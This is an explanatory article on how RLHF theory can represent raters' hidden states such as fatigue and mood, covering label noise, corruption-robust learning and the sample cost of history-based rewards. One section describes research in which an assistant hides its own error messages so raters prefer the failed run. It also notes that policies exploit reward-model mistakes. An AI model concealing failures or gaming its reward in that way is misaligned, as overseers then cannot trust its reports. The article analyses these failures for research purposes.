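# Representing the hidden states of human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

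## How human feedback trains a system, and where the rater's condition enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a good scoring rule but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one, such as summarising an article or answering a question politely. Developers use it to turn language models that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions, and they also apply it in robotics and recommender systems. The people who supply the judgements, called raters, include paid annotators who work through queues of examples and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

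The standard mathematics of the method assumes that a rater's judgment depends only on the material on the screen. But raters also get tired, bored or irritated, or start the day in a good mood, and the same person may rate an answer lower at five in the afternoon than they would have at ten in the morning. The training data include the rating but not the rater's state at the time. Theorists therefore have to work out how to represent this missing information, and how much more feedback a system needs to learn without it.

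### From judgements to a policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a numerical reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had a human overseer compare short segments of the system's behaviour, and assumed that the overseer's choices reflected some reward function. They aimed to produce behaviour the overseer would prefer while asking as few questions as possible.

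*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how the method is now used on language models. It starts with a model already trained to imitate good answers written by people, and then has two stages.

In stage one, raters compare answers to the same prompt. In one of the survey's examples, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma", while another's named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score.

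In stage two, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its answers score highly. Writing x for a prompt, y for an answer, r for the reward model and π for the system's way of answering, the algorithm looks for the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

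The second term penalizes the system for moving away from the starting model π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the penalty's weight. The reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the system will find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

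$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Since these probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

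Raters can also give ratings, which score one output at a time. Theorists call ratings cardinal feedback and comparisons dueling feedback. The rater's condition can affect the two differently. If a bad mood takes half a point off everything, ratings fall, but comparisons don't change under the Bradley–Terry formula. A condition that lowers a rater's opinion of one kind of answer more than another affects both ratings and comparisons. In a user study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people frequently gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that the task's own reward scored about the same. The paper attributes this to preferences that the task's reward leaves out. Shifts in the raters' condition could also contribute, and the result does not separate the two explanations.

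The method also contributes to conditions in the rater that it does not account for. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns people working alongside robots, points out that more feedback improves training but requires more effort from the person. Yes-or-no ratings are quick to give, but each carries so little information that training needs more of them.

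### The terms of the theory

In reinforcement learning theory, an interaction is divided into episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step h, the learner (the algorithm being trained) observes a state s_h and takes an action a_h. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory, and the part up to the current step is a history. Researchers choose how much of an interaction counts as one step. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, take the action to be a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the state to be the text so far. Liu and colleagues use a coarser division, with the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action.

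A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it also depends on earlier states and actions. Rewards can be Markovian or history-dependent in the same sense. The value V(π) of a policy π is its average total reward per episode, and π* is the policy with the highest value.

Two measures say how well a learner does. Regret adds up what it loses on the way. If it plays policy π_t in episode t, its regret after T episodes is

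$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(\pi^{*})-V(\pi_t)\big).$$

Regret grows in proportion to T if the learner never improves, and more slowly, typically like √T, if it does. Sample complexity is the number of episodes needed before the learner can output a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not include the losses along the way. If regret grows like √T, the average loss shrinks like 1/√T, so getting within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. Kausik and colleagues recommend regret for a deployed product that learns from its users, because users receive the bad answers it gives while learning. Sample complexity suits laboratory work in which a reward model replaces people and only the final policy matters.

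### What the learner cannot see about the rater

A hidden state is a condition of the rater, such as fatigue, mood or engagement, that affects the feedback but that the learner does not observe. Preference datasets seldom contain even indirect evidence of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that these datasets usually contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater ID. They usually don't record time on task, breaks, workload or what the rater read earlier.

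Kausik and colleagues draw the motivation for the theory from neuroscience. They cite *The Emergence and Influence of Internal States* (Flavell, Gogolla and colleagues, 2022), a review that describes internal states such as hunger, fear and arousal as "partially hidden variables that profoundly shape perception, cognition, and action". According to the review, an internal state persists after the event that triggered it, scales with the strength of that event, and affects responses to other things. A nervous flyer, for example, stays anxious after landing, grows more anxious in turbulence and may come to dislike helicopters. An observer can infer an internal state from behaviour, though with difficulty. By the same logic, a rater disgruntled after reading three bad answers would carry some of that mood into rating the fourth.

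That is an analogy with indirect support. The review mostly covers worms, flies, zebrafish and mice, and its claim about people is an expectation that the same general principles will apply. It establishes that hidden, persistent states are a normal feature of nervous systems, but it includes no measurements of people labelling text and does not identify which variable a modeller should track.

### Three time scales

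Some conditions change while the rater reads a single output. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a reader whose verdict on a text swings between opposite sentiments from one passage to the next. They also suggest a numerical state between 0 and 1, which represents the reader's confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent answer. In these examples, the output changes the rater's state, and each episode is one output.

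Fatigue builds up more slowly, over a labelling session. Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, modelled it in experiments with about forty people each, who squeezed a handgrip or rested over 120 trials. Fatigue on trial t is a sum,

$$F_t=F_{\mathrm{start}}+RF_t+UF_t.$$

Recoverable fatigue (RF) rises in proportion to the force exerted and falls in proportion to the time rested. Unrecoverable fatigue (UF) only rises, and a few seconds of rest do not reduce it. Gripping a handle is very different from judging prose, but Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, found that fatigue from mental arithmetic followed the same pattern, and that mistakes also made people feel more tired.

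A rater state that lasts a whole session is hard to fit into a theory built on episodes. If each output is its own episode, the mathematics resets with every output even though the rater's fatigue carries over. Either the whole session has to count as one episode, which makes the horizon much longer, or that fatigue becomes an unexplained influence on the current episode.

Raters also differ from one another, and the same rater can differ from day to day. In the fatigue equation, these differences appear in F_start and in how fast each person tires and recovers. *Fatigue and Human Performance* (2022) builds on a framework that separates trait fatigue, which a person experiences over a long period, from state fatigue, which a task brings on. Longer-term conditions like trait fatigue hardly change within a session, whatever the system does. This makes them easier to model in one respect, but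 the system's own behavior doesn't explain them.

### What the rater cannot see about the system

A rater's hidden states are easily confused with gaps in the rater's own knowledge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can suppress its own error messages. The rater sees a clean log, assumes all went well and prefers the run in which the assistant hid the failure. In the paper's model, the rater compares trajectories by their expected reward, given the rater's beliefs about what happened, and training then favours behaviour that looks good over behaviour that is good. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), adds that a rater with the whole record available might still be unable to work out its relevant features.

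Lang and colleagues contrast their work with that of Kausik and colleagues by describing their own human as "stateless", with a fixed reward function and incomplete information about the system. In the hidden-state literature, the rater may see everything the system did, but the learner lacks information about the rater. These two gaps can make each other worse, since a tired rater probably skims the log. They need different remedies, though, because showing the rater more of the log does nothing about fatigue and may well add to it.

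### A running example

The later comparisons use an invented example in which an assistant gives one person four answers in a row, so the horizon is 4. Each answer is either long or short. The person's fatigue, u, is a whole number from 0 to 3 and starts at 0. A long answer raises u by one unless it is already 3, and a short answer lowers it by one unless it is already 0. A long answer earns a reward of 1 − u/3, where u is the fatigue before the answer, because a fresh reader gets full value from the detail and an exhausted reader gets none. A short answer always earns 1/2. The learner observes the answers and some feedback on them, but never u.

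Four long answers earn 1, then 2/3, then 1/3, then 0, for a total of 2.0. Four short answers also earn 2.0. Mixing them does much better:

| Answer | Fatigue before | Reward | Fatigue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |

The total is about 3.17, the highest of the sixteen possible sequences. A short second answer earns slightly less than the 2/3 a long one would have earned, but it leaves the reader rested for the third.

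A learner that ignores fatigue can miss this. In the all-long session, a long answer is worth 1/2 on average, the same as a short answer, so a reward model that scores answers by length alone and learns from the two uniform sessions rates them equally. If the assistant then settles on long answers, it loses about 1.17 per episode, and its regret after a thousand episodes is about 1,170. Fatigue also affects comparisons. If the rater judges the same long and short answers by what each is worth at that moment, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the long answer a 62 per cent chance of winning when u is 0 but 38 per cent when u is 3, which reverses the majority verdict.

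The example simplifies real conditions. Fatigue follows a fixed rule, everyone starts with zero fatigue, and only the recoverable part of the Müller equation is included. The example also makes the substantive and disputable assumption that fatigue changes what an answer is really worth to the person, not just how the person scores it.

There are five main ways to represent u, and they differ in the use they make of the answers already given:

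- As label noise. The learner keeps one score for a long answer and puts the spread between 1 and 0 down to chance.
- As the full interaction history. Every sequence of earlier answers counts as a separate situation, which makes two situations before the second answer, four before the third and eight before the fourth.
- As a quantity decoded from that history. The learner looks for a function, called a decoder, that turns "long, short, long" into u = 1.
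- As a compact state updated step by step. The learner carries forward only the current value of u and moves it up or down after each answer, so there are four values to deal with however long the session lasts.
- As a latent context that the history does not fix. Suppose some people arrive already at u = 2. The sequence of long and short answers is then compatible with more than one level of fatigue, and the learner has to work with a guess about which sort of person it has met.

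## Treating the rater's condition as label noise

The simplest way to handle a rater's fatigue or mood is to leave it out of the model. Each label is then treated as a random draw from one stable probability that people prefer one answer to another. A tired rater's labels are noisier, but with enough labels the noise averages out, so there is no need to track when each rater was tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this the stable-target assumption. Standard reward models depend on it, and it is more reasonable than it looks.

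### Errors that point in no direction

Suppose raters pick the wrong answer on a fraction η of comparisons, at random, and that η is below one half. If p is the true probability that answer y beats answer y′, the labels show

$$p_\eta=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p).$$

Whenever p is above one half, so is p_η, so the noise leaves the answers in the right order but shrinks the gap between them. With η = 0.2, an answer that is one point better should win 73 per cent of comparisons but wins only about 64 per cent, and a reward model fitted to those labels puts its advantage at 0.57 points.

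Because the distortion follows a known formula, a developer can undo it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that if D is the reward difference learned from noisy labels, the true difference is

$$\log\frac{e^{D}-a}{1-a\,e^{D}},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Substituting D = 0.57 and a = 0.25 recovers the original one point. Nobody knows η in practice, so the paper treats a as a setting to tune and proves that setting it too high does no harm. The proof assumes that the better answer would win every time if the labels were clean. If raters truly preferred the better answer 73 per cent of the time, correcting for a nonexistent 20 per cent error rate would inflate that figure to almost 90 per cent, although the ranking would still be right.

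To test the correction, Wang and colleagues reversed some of the labels in public datasets that already contained mistakes. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 20 summaries, and a stronger AI model compared its pick with the system's ordinary output. The standard reward model's pick won 79.4 per cent of the time with no added errors and 69.1 per cent with 40 per cent of the labels reversed, so the model was still useful even without the correction. The corrected model's win rate fell from 82.8 to 77.5 per cent.

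*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models trained on graded preferences. Their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.757 when half were. Accuracy hardly changed when the whole rating scale shifted, which is roughly the effect a generous or grumpy mood would have if it affected all answers equally.

The error rate η can vary between comparisons. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), preference noise typically depends on the item, with more disagreement over ambiguous prompts, and learning accurate rewards from such data remains an open challenge. The correction by Wang and colleagues allows for this variation because it works one comparison at a time, as long as η stays below one half. The noise view can therefore include a tired rater who makes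 more mistakes on long, difficult answers.

### Paying raters to take care

A company can also try to get better labels in the first place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat a rater's engagement as effort. With probability e the rater judges the pair carefully, and otherwise the rater tosses a coin, so the first answer wins with probability

$$e\,p+\frac{1-e}{2}.$$

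They name exhaustion as one cause of low-quality labels. In their model, it has the same effect as a random error rate of (1 − e)/2, where e is the rater's effort. This rate never exceeds one half, so low effort moves every preference towards 50–50 but never reverses it.

It is hard to measure e because there are no known correct labels to check against. If an expert disagrees with a rater, the rater may have been careless or may simply have different taste. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, most comparisons were close calls, and an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell good work from bad. That is a tenth to half of a week's work for someone who labels a thousand pairs a week. They suggest slipping some pairs into the rater's queue a second time instead. A rater who labels at random agrees with their own earlier label half the time,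 while a careful rater nearly always does.

The company can then tie pay to the result. A bonus for passing a check on n labels falls short of an ideal contract, in which the company could see effort directly, by an amount that shrinks like 1/√(n log n). If the company instead pays in proportion to measured quality, the shortfall shrinks faster, like 1/n, and no contract improves on that rate.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, explain that bonuses are slow to work because, as checks on their work become more reliable, raters can ease off until it is only just good enough to pass. They study golden questions, which are test items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Good golden questions are clear-cut and look like the other items. In an experiment with 90 raters, real preference questions that met these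 criteria separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious test items such as "Please select the first option".

These schemes can catch a rater who has stopped reading but are much less likely to catch one who reads carefully in an unusual state. In the four-answer example from the previous section, a fresh reader picks the long answer 62 per cent of the time and an exhausted reader 38 per cent, though both judge honestly. Lowering e can bring 62 per cent down to 50 but not to 38. The other effort model that Liu, Cai and colleagues consider, in which low commitment shrinks the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, has the same limit.

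Golden questions are poor at detecting such states because their answers are clear-cut. Suppose a mood is strong enough to turn an even choice into 65–35. If it pushes raters away from the right answer to a question that 95 per cent of careful raters get right, 91 per cent still get it right, so a rater in that mood usually passes and collects the bonus. Repeated pairs don't help much either if the mood lasts all session, because the rater gives the same skewed answer twice.

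### Limiting the damage from bad labels

Corruption-robust learning drops the idea that errors are random. It allows some labels to be wrong in any way at all, even by malicious design, and limits how many there can be. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a separate disturbance δ_i to the reward difference in each comparison i,

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')+\delta_i\big),$$

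and assumes that δ_i is zero for most of them. A rater's biases and mistakes then affect only a fraction of the data, and the learner can look for the few labels that don't fit.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one when a fraction ε of a fixed dataset is corrupt. The bound grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover all the options well, and like ε^{1/4} under a weaker condition. The second guarantee is not very reassuring, since ε^{1/4} is already about 0.32 when one label in a hundred is corrupt.

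Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that asks for one comparison per episode while an adversary flips at most C labels over T episodes. Their main results concern a learner that cares most about its worst outcomes. For one that cares about average reward, and already knows how its actions change the state, regret is at most of order

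$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\big(\sqrt{T}+C\big),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The √T part is the ordinary cost of learning, and C is the price of the flipped labels. The algorithm keeps that price down by giving less weight to comparisons unlike those it has already seen, where one false label would do the most damage. In simulations of the risk-averse version with 20 flips in 6,000 episodes, this roughly halved regret compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. The learner has to know an upper limit on C in advance.

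This result is strong when the number of bad labels is fixed, because their effect per episode goes to zero as T grows. But if a fixed share of labels is bad, C grows with T and the effect per episode does not go to zero. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the share of wrong labels in preference data does not fall as developers collect more.

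Their own method weights each comparison, and lowers the weight when the label strongly contradicts what the model has learned so far. They tested it on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 45.9 per cent against a DPO model trained on unaltered labels when 10 per cent of its labels were flipped at random, and 34.5 per cent when 30 per cent were flipped. The weighted method stayed between 53 and 55 per cent throughout.

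The result was much worse when the errors were systematic. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues made wrong labels more likely when an irrelevant feature was present. The standard method's estimate of what people wanted was then off by 0.591 radians (about 34 degrees). The best of the seven methods they tried was off by 0.566, while a learner that knew which labels were wrong was off by 0.153. Random flips also left a sizeable error in this simulation, but that error comes from lost information, and more data should reduce it.

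They also show why it is hard to clean up labels one at a time. If one answer is better by one point, even a learner given the true rewards will misjudge whether a label has been flipped at least 27 per cent of the time, assuming flipped and sound labels are equally common. A rater who favours short answers when tired makes errors that correlate with length, so the labels look like a preference for short answers. A method that relies on the majority pattern in the data is likely to learn that preference.

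### When raters shift in the same direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the rater's condition into the Bradley–Terry model. If s is the rater's state, the reward of an answer can depend on it:

$$p_s(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big).$$

The learner doesn't see s, so what it fits is the average over the states in which raters happened to be working:

$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

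If states vary independently from label to label and the probabilities p_s are centred on the stable target, their average equals the target, and the error in the average of n labels shrinks like 1/√n. The noise view is right in this case. If the rewards are centred instead of the probabilities, however, the average probability moves towards one half, because the logistic curve is flatter at its ends. A symmetric spread of moods then shrinks reward differences much as random label flips do, but doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

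Even if the label noise cancels out perfectly, averaging over levels of fatigue still hides the gain from mixing long and short answers, as in the four-answer example.

A persistent shift does not cancel at all. Say that a fraction f of labels come from raters in a shifted state, and that the shift moves the probability of preferring y from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average is then

$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta.$$

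In one of the paper's examples, f is 20 per cent and δ is 0.15, so the average shifts by 0.03. More data reduce the random error but not the shift, so the learner's estimate converges on a slightly wrong value. With 10,000 independent labels on an even comparison, the standard error is 0.005, one-sixth of the shift. In Ni and Lai's bound, the shift is equivalent to changing about 30 labels in every thousand, so C grows in proportion to the amount of data.

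A shift of 0.03 sounds harmless, but training can magnify it. If the true preference is even, the labels now favour y by 53 to 47, and the reward model gives y an advantage of

$$\Delta r=\log\frac{0.53}{0.47}-\log\frac{0.50}{0.50}\approx 0.12.$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk then work out how the shift affects the second stage of training, writing λ for the penalty weight that the previous section called τ. If training reaches its optimum, the shift multiplies the odds of producing y rather than y′ by exp(0.12/λ). That factor is 1.13 with λ = 1 and about 3.3 with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the setting Luo and colleagues used for their language model, it would be over 160,000. How much of the effect appears in practice depends on the model and the training procedure.

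Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a queue of upsetting material may also shift together. This correlation reduces the amount of independent evidence. It leaves the average shift unchanged, because the expected value of an average does not depend on whether its parts are correlated. For clusters of n raters, each giving one label, with correlation ρ inside a cluster, survey statisticians divide the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ to get the effective number of independent raters. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. Hiring more people into the same five clusters hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 50.

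When a comparison splits raters evenly, the standard error is about 0.016 with 1,000 independent raters and about 0.072 with 48. A shift of 0.03 is barely detectable with 1,000 raters and too small to detect with 48, although it is present in both datasets. The usual checks can also miss it, because raters who have shifted together still agree with one another, and a reward model tested on held-out labels from the same people will score well.

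All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, which is different work. What the paper offers is a hypothesis, that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers full of immediate comfort and unconditional validation, along with five predictions:

- Raters' preference for such answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen.
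- Models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained by raters who worked under different conditions differ most on those emotional prompts.
- Affected models spend more of a reply on validation and less on steering the user towards help.
- On borderline safety prompts, affected models lean towards supportive conversation rather than a stock refusal.

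Only the first is about the raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern the models' output, where deliberate design or different training data could produce the same pattern. The hypothesis would be weaker if an auditor accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions and found that preference labels were stable over time. Mathematically, averaging would not remove a shared shift, but the size of any such shift is still unknown.

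### Labels with no preference behind them

The noise view also assumes that the rater has a preference, which the label may record wrongly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sometimes the rater has no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The paper distinguishes these two cases from genuine preferences and from mistakes caused by the task itself.

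Its evidence comes from two datasets in which the same person rated the same or very similar material more than once. In one, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, a rater scored a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. Less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

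Several good arguments support the noise view. A label with no preference behind it is random, and random labels are the kind the effort model handles best. A preference formed on the spot may still be worth learning, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that choosing A over B in 75 per cent of contexts is a usable weak preference. They also accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, fit the standard assumptions well. They have not shown that filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. The 13-point gap may be partly an effect of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

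The replies work less well for answers that follow the wording of a question or the order of the options, because those errors do have a direction. Carelessness also does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. The paper treats the three scores for a chatbot's "Hi there!" as the absence of a preference, but a rater whose opinion of the greeting depended on their mood could have given the same scores. Nobody recorded the rater's mood, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

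The best way to defend treating the rater's condition as label noise is to make the noise model richer, for example by giving each rater their own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but doubt that one noise model can properly handle both missing and unstable preferences. Fixed parameters can describe a rater who is always harsh or always careless, but describing one who tires during the day requires a parameter that changes with the hour. A noise model with such a parameter is already a model of the rater's hidden state. The learner then has to estimate that state, often using only the record of what the rater has seen so far.

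## Using the whole history as the state, and why it costs exponentially many samples

The most cautious way to use the record of what a rater has seen is to treat each complete history as a separate state. This requires no theory of how fatigue or mood works, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and so can the number of ratings the learner needs.

### How a history makes the reward Markovian

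*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for bringing coffee, but only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same action in the same state earns the reward only some of the time. Adding to the state whether an earlier request is still unfilled makes the reward Markovian.

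A complete history contains every observed fact that could be missing. Write the history up to step h as

$$x_h=(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\ldots,s_h).$$

Taking action a_h and observing the next state s_{h+1} extends the history x_h to x_{h+1}. Any reward that depends on the observed past is then a function of x_h and a_h. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines the general problem similarly, with rewards and policies that take a whole sequence of states as input.

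The rater's hidden state is not part of the history, but a learner can manage without it. Kausik and colleagues let the hidden state u_h depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier hidden states, and allow it to be partly random. For each history, the average reward is

$$f_h(x_h,a_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)\mid x_h,a_h\big].$$

They prove that any policy that chooses its actions from the history has the same value whether it is calculated from f or from the full hidden process. The proof averages first over the hidden states compatible with a history, then over the histories. A learner that knew f could therefore find the best history-based policy without knowing whether fatigue exists, what it is or how fast it builds up. If a rater arrives in a bad mood that doesn't show in the history, f averages over the rater's possible moods.

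### What a policy without memory loses

A developer could avoid needing exponentially many samples by ignoring the past, but Kausik and colleagues use a small example to show that the resulting loss in performance can be large and permanent.

The environment has two observed states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2. Every episode starts in s1, and the assistant takes three actions. Each later state is s1 or s2 with equal probability, whatever the assistant does. The rater wants a2 until s2 appears, and a1 from then on. The reward is 1 if all three actions follow this rule and 0 otherwise. For example, s2 could be a message asking for shorter answers, a2 a long answer, and a1 a short one.

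A policy with memory always succeeds. A memoryless policy can get the first two steps right, even if it never looks back. The first answer should be long. At step two, s1 means that nobody has asked for shorter answers yet, and s2 means that the person is asking now. Step three is harder. If the state is s1, the person may or may not have asked at step two, and a memoryless policy cannot tell. Let q be the probability that it chooses a2 there. The four possible sequences are equally likely:

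| State at step 2 | State at step 3 | Right action at step 3 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s1 | a2 | q |
| s1 | s2 | a1 | 1 |
| s2 | s1 | a1 | 1 − q |
| s2 | s2 | a1 | 1 |

The average is 3/4 for every value of q. A memoryless policy therefore loses at least a quarter of a point per episode, and its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes. More data can't help, because no better memoryless policy exists. Longer episodes don't help either, since the first three actions still have to be right.

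A noise model would explain these failures incorrectly. Given only step three and state s1, a long answer is right half the time, so the model would imply that people have no preference, even though the rater has a definite preference each time.

The policy with memory needs only one bit of information, whether s2 has appeared. A complete history includes that bit and a lot that doesn't affect the reward.

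### Counting the histories

With S observed states, A actions and H steps, there are on the order of (SA)^H histories. For example, 5 states and 4 actions give only 20 state-action pairs, but over 10 steps they give 20^10, or about 10^13, histories. At one episode per second, trying every complete history once would take about 325,000 years.

Short sessions avoid this problem. The four-answer fatigue example has only 15 histories, about the same as the maximum of 16 combinations of step and fatigue level. With 30 answers, there are about a billion histories but at most 120 such combinations. A rater who labels a thousand pairs in a forty-hour week gives 30 answers in a little over an hour. If a whole day's 200 items count as one episode, there are about 10^60 histories.

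There are even more policies than histories, because a policy can choose separately at each history. Kausik and colleagues put the number at about A^{(SA)^H}, which is doubly exponential. A common way to prove that a learner's estimates are accurate for every policy at once requires an amount of data that grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. The logarithm usually keeps this amount manageable even for large classes of policies, but here it is itself about (SA)^H.

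The number of samples grows exponentially when the state stores the whole history, but some history-dependent rewards need very little of it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) studies agents that combine several objectives with different time preferences. The combined reward depends on the past, and adding the full history to the state would require exponentially many samples. The paper instead adds one number per objective, updated at each step, which is enough to make the reward Markovian.

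### Relearning what happens next

A learner that treats histories as unrelated states has to learn, for each history, what is likely to happen next and how much reward each action earns. Each can take exponentially many episodes to learn, but only the rewards require that many if we make no further assumptions about them.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the whole history as the state would estimate the next-state probabilities separately for each history. Kausik and colleagues assume that the observed states are Markovian even though the rewards are not, so the learner can pool data from all histories that end in the same state and action. With 5 states and 4 actions, it has to learn 20 probability distributions instead of about 10^13. Kausik and colleagues give algorithms that use this reduction.

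The assumption fits an annotator who works through a fixed queue, since tiredness changes the ratings but not the next prompt. It fits a chatbot user less well, because an annoyed user may write a different next message than a contented one would. The current message and answer then do not determine the probability of each possible next message, and pooling the data would mix annoyed users with contented ones.

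### Learning an arbitrary reward

Pooling doesn't help learn the reward if the reward can be any function of the history. The standard example is a combination lock.

The lock has H dials with A positions each, and one secret combination opens it. The learner sets the dials in order, one per step. The observed state never changes, and the learner receives no feedback until it has set the last dial. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) analyses a version in which the right combination earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other combination earns it with probability 1/2. The corresponding rater would approve of each session with probability 1/2, except after one exact sequence of answers, when approval would be slightly more likely.

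Since the learner finds out nothing along the way, choosing a sequence is a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing one arm of a slot machine with A^H arms. Playing one arm provides no information about any other.

It takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from a fair one. The learner doesn't know which sequence to test, so it has to spread its attempts over all A^H of them. This gives a total of about A^H/ε² episodes. More precisely, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that for ε up to about 0.35, and

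$$T\le\frac{A^{H}}{72\,\varepsilon^{2}},$$

no algorithm finds the right combination with probability above 2/3, averaged over the possible combinations. With 4 positions, 10 dials and ε = 0.1, there are about a million combinations, and after 1.4 million episodes every algorithm still has at least a one-in-three chance of failure. Five more dials raise that figure to about 1.5 billion episodes.

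The regret bound follows from choosing the least convenient ε for a given number of episodes. Once T is at least A^H/9, set ε = √(A^H/(72T)). The learner then plays a wrong sequence in at least a third of episodes on average, and loses ε each time, so

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon T}{3}\ \approx\ 0.04\,\sqrt{A^{H}\,T}.$$

Regret eventually grows more slowly than T, but only after roughly as many episodes as there are combinations.

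The √(A^H·T) bound requires wrong combinations to earn rewards too, as they do through the coin flips in the version above. Kausik and colleagues state the bound for a lock on which wrong combinations always earn zero, but on that lock a single reward identifies the combination, so the learner can stop searching and its regret levels off at roughly A^H. On both locks, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with H.

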